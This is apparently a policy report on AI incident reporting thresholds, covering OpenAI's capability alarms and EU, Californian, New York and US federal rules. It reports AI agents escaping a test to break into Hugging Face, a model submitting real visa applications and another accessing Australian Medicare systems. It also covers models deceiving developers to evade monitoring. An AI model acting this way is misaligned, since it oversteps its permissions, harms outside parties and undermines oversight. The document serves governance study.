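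GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the challenges in a more realistic set from Irregular, an outside security laboratory. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. On the consistency test, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. Each model attempted 34 challenges three times, so they differed by about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI's leaders also considered other evidence, but if this test was decisive, chance could easily have changed the outcome.

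The alarm about GPT-6 Astra was more serious. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. One way for a model to reach this level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced stricter security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

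Further tests supported the alarm. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. This evidence comes from the company itself, but it is much stronger than anything OpenAI published to support the earlier alarms.

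The disruption caused by the Astra alarm is difficult to measure. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it had also paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early results on Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards.

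The phrase "cannot rule out" leaves the threshold unclear. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current tests can never rule out a capability, because better tools or prompts might still bring it out. If OpenAI took its phrase literally, it would have to raise the alarm for every model. But it did rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in the skills needed to improve AI systems, so it must accept some level of doubt. If it stated that level as a probability, outsiders could work out how much worse it considers a missed warning than a false alarm.

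### What a laboratory trial found

OpenAI's biology alarm rests on the claim that AI could help novices do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this claim in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

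The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, although this difference could be due to chance. They were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

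This result does not refute the biology alarm. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial's sensitivity, meaning its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, was only 36%. If someone initially put the chance of an effect that large at 10%, and the trial had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the negative result should lower their estimate only to about 7%. If a missed warning is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, 7% is still well above the threshold for raising an alarm.

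The result also doesn't confirm the alarm, because the interval includes no effect and even a slight disadvantage from using AI. Getting further through a procedure may also not lead to a finished virus. The trial does provide some evidence against a very large average benefit from the models of the time, since the interval's upper end is 2.62. But researchers have not agreed on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful, so even a precise estimate would not have settled whether a model was High.

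The trial also addressed a somewhat different question from OpenAI's. Most participants were undergraduates, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. OpenAI's experts were more worried about a resourceful novice who keeps trying. A few such people could matter a great deal without changing the average. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into a complete project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. ChatGPT agent is not on the published list of models, though GPT-5 became available partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

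### The case for and against low thresholds

One argument for low thresholds is that tests often underestimate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. Any alert threshold between 5% and 71% would have missed this capability in the original test. A false alarm is also usually easier to undo than a missed warning, since a company can lift restrictions after further tests but cannot take back an attack.

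A low threshold helps only if warning signs appear before the danger. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might gain the skills that testers watch for at the same time as the dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold on such a test would produce more false alarms without giving any more notice.

Besides wasting money on extra tests and security, false alarms can make computer systems less secure. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If a company restricts a model that isn't dangerous, the people who protect computer systems lose a useful tool. C_F should include this loss.

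The loss of trust is harder to include, because each false alarm affects how people respond to the next one. Suppose a network with a low threshold catches 95% of real dangers, but defenders are so tired of false alarms that they act on only half of its warnings. Another network catches 80%, and defenders act on 90% of its warnings. Defenders then respond to 48% of real dangers with the first network and 72% with the second, even though the first catches more. How quickly defenders would lose trust in warnings about AI can only be guessed.

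The case for a low threshold is convincing for confidential reports and for safeguards that a company can easily lift. It is much weaker for public alarms and long pauses, where each mistake does more harm and everyone can see it. Careful wording can limit the damage to trust. OpenAI wrote in its documents that it could not be certain GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but Sam Altman called it the first model that "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). If later tests had shown that the model was below the threshold, Altman would have seemed to raise a false alarm, but the documents would still have been accurate.

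## What must be reported, to whom and how soon

The *reporting threshold* is the rule for which findings or events a site must or should report. The case for a low threshold is strongest when reports are confidential, but most laws that require AI developers to report set a high one, usually serious harm. These laws therefore produce mainly incident reports, while capability findings reach governments by other routes or not at all.

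*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is formal notification to a designated authority. Only incident reporting needs an exact trigger and deadline, because a developer can break the law by failing to report.

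The table compares the main rules in force or adopted by December 2026. The European and state duties fall on developers, so an independent evaluator who finds something alarming has no duty under them to tell anyone.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit | Near misses | Internal use | Capability findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No | Unclear for models not on the EU market | Not as incidents, but a scientific panel can send an alert |
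| EU code of practice (voluntary to sign) | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | As in the Act | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Only as background to a serious incident | As in the Act | In a report on each model at release |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, apart from some cases of deception | Yes, if the incident meets the definition | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use |
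| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Control incident or near miss | CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | None binding | Yes | Yes | No |

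### The European Union

The AI Act's reporting duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A *serious incident* is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
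- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining kinds of harm. Cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and cases in which the model copies its weights out by itself.

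The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If the company suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm, it must report without waiting for proof, so the first report can be short. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These later reports address the common objection to tight deadlines that nobody understands an incident after two days.

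Under the European system, companies report near misses only when a serious incident follows. A company reporting such an incident should include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. According to its preamble, a model that a company uses only for internal processes does not count as on the market if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear how far this exempts an unreleased model that escapes from a test and attacks a company in Europe.

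### The qualified alert

Article 90 of the AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, raise an alarm before anything has gone wrong. The panel can send the office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a point of contact at the developer.

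The AI Office informs the board of member states' representatives and can then demand documents and test the model. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concerns, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

An alert requires only a reason to suspect a risk, a far lower threshold than a death or a crippled power grid, so it suits capability findings well. But the panel has no duty to send one, and the AI Office has no duty to act on it. The panel also cannot directly observe work inside a laboratory. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but must first know enough to justify the request. An alert is therefore most likely to help when a danger is already visible from outside, for example in a released model, or when an evaluator or employee tells a panel member about it.

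### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must report a *critical safety incident*, which means any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
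- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

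Under the clauses on weights and loss of control, the duty to report begins only once someone has died or suffered an injury. Such a report may help prevent a second incident, but it comes too late to warn of the first. Only the clause on deception works as an early warning, and before that clause applies, a developer has to make a difficult judgement about catastrophic risk.

The law partly makes up for this by separately requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Through them, the state can learn of capability findings before any harm occurs. But a finding made just after one summary could go unreported for three months, long enough for task length in the earlier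 example to grow by 68%.

New York's legislature originally chose a broader trigger. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 covered a model acting without a user's request, the escape of model weights and critical failures of a developer's controls. Developers would have had to report such an event if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that reduced the kinds of event developers will have to report and brought the law much closer to California's, though New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours.

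### The voluntary federal practices

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. On 16 October 2026, three agencies published voluntary guidance instead. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. (The NSA is the National Security Agency.)

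The guidance defines a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the scope of the agent's task or ensuring human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

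A control incident is one in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) illustrates the difference with a test at Anthropic. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. This looks very much like a control incident rather than a conventional cyber intrusion, since the model did not break into the department's systems and the department processed none of the applications.

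The word "uninstructed" excludes some dangerous events. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. The agencies have good reason to make the distinction, since an agent that was tricked needs a different remedy from one that ignores its limits unprompted. But investigators often cannot tell at first which has happened. If a site waits to report until it is sure, defenders lose time to respond.

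Developers have more discretion over what counts as "significant". The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses. They also list severity scoring as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore both follow the guidance and still treat the same event differently.

### What the agencies want to know

A developer should first meet any legal duties, including reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement. The agencies then ask the developer to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

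The developer should also notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if the agents used those systems only to reach another target. It should give their security staff timelines and transcripts. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

None of this covers a finding that a model has a dangerous capability, by itself. If a model finds a way to disable a power station because its testers asked it to, it was following instructions. CAISSI may still learn about the skill through its own tests or its agreements with developers, but the October guidance includes no request to report it.

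Who receives reports may also affect what developers are willing to send. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI's staff also report informally to a White House office, so a company that thinks it is writing only to a technical centre may also be writing to political officials.

### One break-in under different rules

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much reporting thresholds differ between California and the EU. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the authorities in the EU.

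California's answer follows from its emphasis on physical injury and catastrophic damage. The break-in led to no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. Whether the clause on deception applies is more arguable. It has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test of cyber skills, so the exception would not clearly apply. The answer would then depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, and whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Someone who sees a successful attack on another company as a sign that a worse one could follow might reasonably conclude that it did show such a risk.

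Under the EU's code of practice, a "serious cybersecurity breach" must be reported within five days, even if no one is injured. This category fits the break-in best. OpenAI's notification does not prove that the company had a duty to report, because a cautious company might notify the authorities anyway.

The federal guidance did not exist in July, but the break-in would have counted as a control incident under it because the agents left the scope of their test and attacked a company without being told to. The guidance is voluntary, so OpenAI could still have chosen not to report the break-in.

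What counts as a near miss thus depends on how a rule defines an incident. The break-in was at most a near miss by California's standard, a sign that worse could happen. Under the federal standard, it was a full incident, and a near miss would have been an escape attempt that OpenAI stopped at the edge of the test environment. A law that added near misses to California's current definition might cover the break-in but not the failed escape.

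The visa applications fall even further below the legal thresholds. They caused no physical harm and are hard to fit into any of the EU's categories. Only the federal guidance clearly covers them, but Anthropic told the government about them before the agencies published that guidance.

### When the clock starts

The *detection delay* is the time from an event to its discovery, and the *reporting delay* is the time from discovery to notifying an authority. California's 15-day limit starts at discovery, and the EU code's limits start when the company learns that its model was involved, so neither restricts the detection delay.

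A strict deadline can be much less useful if it runs from the day a company discovers an incident. According to TechRadar, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and the company took 72 days to notice. No reporting law clearly covered the event. If one had, a limit of 15 days from discovery would have allowed the report to arrive 87 days after the tip, and a 72-hour limit would have cut that only to 75 days.

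Requiring monitoring good enough to find such events sooner would be better than starting the deadline at the event itself, which would be unfair to a company that could not have known about it. The federal guidance at least recommends that developers monitor the model, the software around it, the computers it runs on and the network, and that they test whether their monitors work.

The law also has to give developers a designated contact, because even a prompt report can be delayed for days if it goes somewhere that nobody treats as urgent. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August. It told the government in September through a low-level public email inbox, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards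 and criminal penalties*.

### What Washington is designing

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force wants developers to report more than the law requires. In early October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force declared that reporting and correcting incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the announcement did not specify any penalties or any way of checking compliance.

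The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of its vice chairs, is responsible for building the reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems. This scope is broader than that of the October guidance, under which a jailbreak would not count as a control incident because it involves an attacker. Stan also noted that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

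Two days later, Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). On 12 November, Michael told the task force that he had made progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The December milestones that Reuters reported include no date for a reporting system.

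Until the task force makes its recommendations, developers know that the administration expects immediate reports, but not which events to report or what happens if they don't. A company can therefore easily report dramatic events that will become public anyway and keep quiet about ambiguous ones, which are more useful as warnings.

NIST is also working on more detailed guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise the agency's main incident handbook. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST also intends to study what technical evidence an AI incident report should contain.

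### What Australia has promised

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review after the Medicare incident and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. The third recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it contains no reporting rule or start date. Some headlines went further than the text, including The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

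The Australian government seems to intend to make reporting mandatory. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that national standards due by the end of 2026 would mandate a proper way to notify the authorities, according to Head Topics, although the length of the reporting period was still unclear. Australia also plans an AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties. The government will consider six duties for AI companies, including prompt notification of incidents, independent assessment of models and safety controls throughout development, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

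The proposed trigger would cover "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents involving agents, and the review did not intend this list to be complete. If the final rule keeps this wording, Australia could require reports of events like the visa applications, which the American states leave out. But nearly every model sometimes does something its developer did not intend. Without a test of severity, a developer would have to either report constantly or set its own threshold.

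### The case for wider rules

GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported and investigated, or that other companies learn from them. It points out that the public heard about recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, victims and the companies' own disclosures. It wants mandatory reporting to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, as well as near misses.

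The argument for reporting near misses is partly statistical. As an invented example, suppose that agents across the industry try to leave their test environments 100 times a year and succeed in 2% of cases. An authority that hears only about successful escapes receives about two reports a year. If the number of attempts doubles, it should expect four, but it would get four or more by chance in about one year in seven even if nothing had changed. If it also hears about failed attempts, it sees those rise from 98 to about 196 and can be confident that something has changed. The rise might reflect better monitoring rather than worse behaviour, but either would be worth knowing.

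Including training and testing in reporting rules matters because agents can now do damage before release. California's definition of an incident already covers unreleased models, so adding the words "internal use" would achieve little unless the state also lowered the level of harm that triggers a report.

GovAI also recommends that the law specify what evidence developers must keep. The EU code requires signatories to keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years, but investigators also need material from before anyone knew there was an incident. The law could use the list in the federal guidance, which includes model weights and intermediate versions, the test environment, network logs and the actions that an agent attempted but the system rejected. Records of rejected actions are especially useful for near misses, since they may be the only trace of one. National Law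 Review warns that keeping so much could conflict with companies' privacy obligations and their rules for deleting old data.

Even when a developer's report is complete, the developer still controls how the incident is described, so GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU received a notification about Hugging Face, but its rules did not require an outside investigation or oblige OpenAI to routinely share the lessons with other developers. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited, and GovAI says they left important questions unanswered. GovAI also proposes better ways to trace an action to the agent that took it, checks that developers fix what went wrong, and legal protection for companies that report candidly.

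### The objection from burden and volume

Broader reporting rules produce more reports to review, a problem US regulators have already faced in cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. Companies objected that CISA's draft defined incidents so broadly that low-impact reports would flood the agency, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). They also objected to overlap with other rules and to handing over sensitive information. The White House was still reviewing the final rule in November 2026, four years after the law passed, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

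CISA's rule is a limited comparison because it would cover large parts of the economy and put the reporting duty on the victims of attacks. The burden is much easier to justify under rules for frontier AI, which put the duty on a handful of wealthy developers, who already have to investigate what their own models did.

The number of reports is a more serious worry for the recipient. TechRadar's contributor counted about 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions, which four developers disclosed between July and October, and put the likely total above 80. A total of 80 over that period would mean about 240 a year. If each came with ten near misses, a ratio invented for illustration, there would be 2,640 reports a year. The 15-person office that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed would then receive 176 per staff member, or between three and four a week. The office could read them all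 but investigate only a small fraction.

Overlapping reporting requirements add to developers' work. From January, one serious event could require reports to New York within 72 hours, the EU within five days and California within 15 days. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Under California's law, the Office of Emergency Services may allow developers to meet the state's reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, so a well-designed federal system could replace some of the duplicate reports.

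The objection is convincing against a rule that requires a full report on every near miss within three days, as if it were a disaster, but it is a weak argument against collecting near misses at all. A developer could report a serious control incident at once and send the rest in a short monthly table that lists what each agent attempted and which safeguard stopped it. An authority could then ask for details of the few cases that look new or keep recurring. California already collects risk assessments in periodic summaries, so this would extend a familiar method to events that its law does not currently cover.

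## Why developers and evaluators report too little or too much

A legal duty to report helps only if sites comply, and much of the information a network needs falls outside any such duty. Whether a site reports depends largely on what it expects to lose by reporting or by staying silent.

### The cost of speaking and the cost of silence

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list four reasons for a developer to hold back. A report could give away trade secrets, damage the company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits, or put it at a disadvantage if its competitors report nothing. It could also delay a release. Silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out. A developer that considered only its own interests would report if

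cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being found out

In an invented example, an agent damages another company's systems during a test. Reporting this would cost the developer $12 million: $6 million in expected liability, $3 million from a delayed release, $2 million in lost sales and $1 million in leaked secrets. If someone else uncovered the event, the developer would lose the same $12 million, pay a penalty of $20 million and lose another $8 million in business for having hidden it. That makes $40 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, silence costs $8 million on average, so the developer says nothing. Three changes to the rules have different effects:

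| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 million | $8 million | Stay silent |
| A safe harbour removes liability for events the developer reports | $6 million | $8 million | Report |
| The chance of discovery doubles to 40% | $12 million | $16 million | Report |
| The penalty doubles to $40 million | $12 million | $12 million | Either |

Doubling the chance of discovery does more to encourage reporting than doubling the penalty, because a developer that is found out also suffers all the losses besides the penalty. Real penalties are also small. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that could be fined.

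Developers run a real risk of discovery when an incident affects outsiders. CNA reported in November that OpenAI and other developers had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. But a failed escape or an alarming test result has no victim who might notice it. If the chance of discovery were 2%, silence would cost $0.8 million in the example, so a developer would report only if reporting cost less than that.

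Companies do not always decide whether to report based on self-interest alone. Anthropic told the government about its model's visa applications although no law clearly required it to. But a network that relies on goodwill will get the fewest reports from the least cooperative companies.

### What holds developers back

A good incident report says what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these details are just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In November 2026 the US Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force's stated targets are misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law. A developer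 reporting an honest accident may therefore have little to fear, but its lawyers may still advise it to write as little as possible.

A developer can also avoid having anything to report by testing or monitoring less. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some companies from testing rigorously. Weak monitoring benefits a company similarly, because legal deadlines for reporting start when it discovers a problem.

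Kolt and colleagues propose *differential disclosure* to address the fear of helping competitors. Government would receive a model's technical details, while other developers would learn only about the risks and remedies. A developer could also limit a report on a dangerous capability to certain agencies. In the example, this might keep the developer from losing $1 million through leaked secrets, but that would not be enough to change the decision.

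Developers might benefit from reporting if they received other companies' reports in return. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose giving safety information only to developers that contribute it. They also suggest that each developer pay a deposit and get it back in instalments while it participates in good faith. The deposit would discourage companies from leaving the scheme, but a developer that withheld a finding would lose money only if someone noticed.

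Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The institute found it unclear how exactly companies use the agreement.

### Evaluators, staff and outside researchers

An independent evaluator usually faces no penalty for silence, because reporting laws apply to developers. If it reports a finding without the developer's permission, it may break a confidentiality agreement and lose access to the next model, and it can do little of its work without access. An evaluator may therefore understate an uncertain finding or wait for more evidence, even when a central body would want to hear about it at once. A contract could reduce this pressure by allowing the evaluator to send urgent findings to a named government office without that permission.

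Employees are often the first to know about a danger and have the most to lose personally by reporting it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

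Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity. These laws did not help the signatories, because the risks they feared were not illegal. Most capability findings also fall outside these laws, since a company usually breaks no law by training a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections, and she disputes its explanation. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company.

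California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover reports of security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Covering failures to respond would help employees whose company has broken no other law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

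An employee may see one alarming result without knowing about the tests that explain it, so some whistleblowers' warnings will be false alarms. A confidential channel limits the harm they do. Someone who has to go to the press instead will either wait until they are very sure or raise a public alarm that is hard to withdraw.

A researcher who finds that a released model can help with an attack can post the finding online, move on to other work, or tell the developer, which may ignore the message. Outside researchers face this choice most often, because they may have no obvious office to report to.

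### When reporting everything is the safest choice

Heavy penalties for silence can produce too many reports. Suppose sending a report costs a site $1,000, and failing to report a real danger costs it $10 million. The site will then report anything with more than a 0.01% chance of being real. For the most doubtful cases, the central body would have to check about 10,000 reports to find one real danger. The site has no reason to send fewer reports, because it doesn't pay for the checking.

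Vague definitions make both over-reporting and under-reporting worse. A company that is unsure whether a finding counts may report it just in case. If it is also unsure whether legal protection for reports would cover the finding, it may keep quiet.

The US CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, is a cautionary example. American law requires online platforms to send it reports of the child sexual abuse material they find. Platforms can face large fines for knowingly failing to report, but they face no comparable penalty for sending useless reports. The CyberTipline received more than 36 million reports in 2023.

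In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Shelby Grossman and colleagues at Stanford interviewed people at platforms, the centre and police forces. They found that the number of reports overwhelmed police, but the deeper problem was deciding which ones to pursue. Two reports could look alike even though only one led to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic information about the suspect. Some platforms did not mark images that users were spreading as a joke or out of outrage, and these took up officers' time. If nobody at the platform had looked at a file before sending it, the centre generally could not open it, and police might need a warrant to do so.

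Fear of fines is only part of the explanation. The Stanford researchers also blamed platforms for putting too little engineering work into their reports. An AI network would have far fewer sites and reports, so the poor quality of the platforms' reports is more relevant to it than their volume. A site can satisfy a duty to report with a notice too thin to act on, especially if the law punishes only failure to report.

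### How aviation persuaded pilots to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began receiving the reports instead the following year. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it.

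A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call to ask for details. They then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the reporter and add the account to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the people who can fix it.

The reporter also receives limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will normally not impose a fine or suspension on someone who reported to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

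The immunity makes reporting worthwhile even for a pilot who is unlikely to be caught, because filing a report takes almost no effort and protects against a penalty that could damage a career.

This insurance also biases the data. A pilot who may have broken a rule has a stronger reason to file than one who saw a hazard but did nothing wrong. Voluntary reports can reveal that a hazard exists, but NASA warns that its reports cannot show how common a problem is. For example, if 1,000 near misses happen each year and people report 10% of them, NASA receives 100 reports. If a safety campaign raises the share to 20%, NASA receives 200, even though flying is no more dangerous.

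### What AI lacks

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub for reports of AI incidents and dangerous capabilities, modeled on the aviation system. The hub would cost $10–25 million a year. Reporters could reveal their identity only to its staff, and contributors might get earlier or fuller access to the data. Croxton and colleagues wanted NIST to run the hub because the agency works closely with companies but does not enforce rules against them.

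They also wanted the form to require as little information as possible, so that it would not put companies off. The CyberTipline shows the risk of asking for too little. NASA handles this by accepting a short account and then calling the person who wrote it, which takes skilled staff but keeps the first report easy to file.

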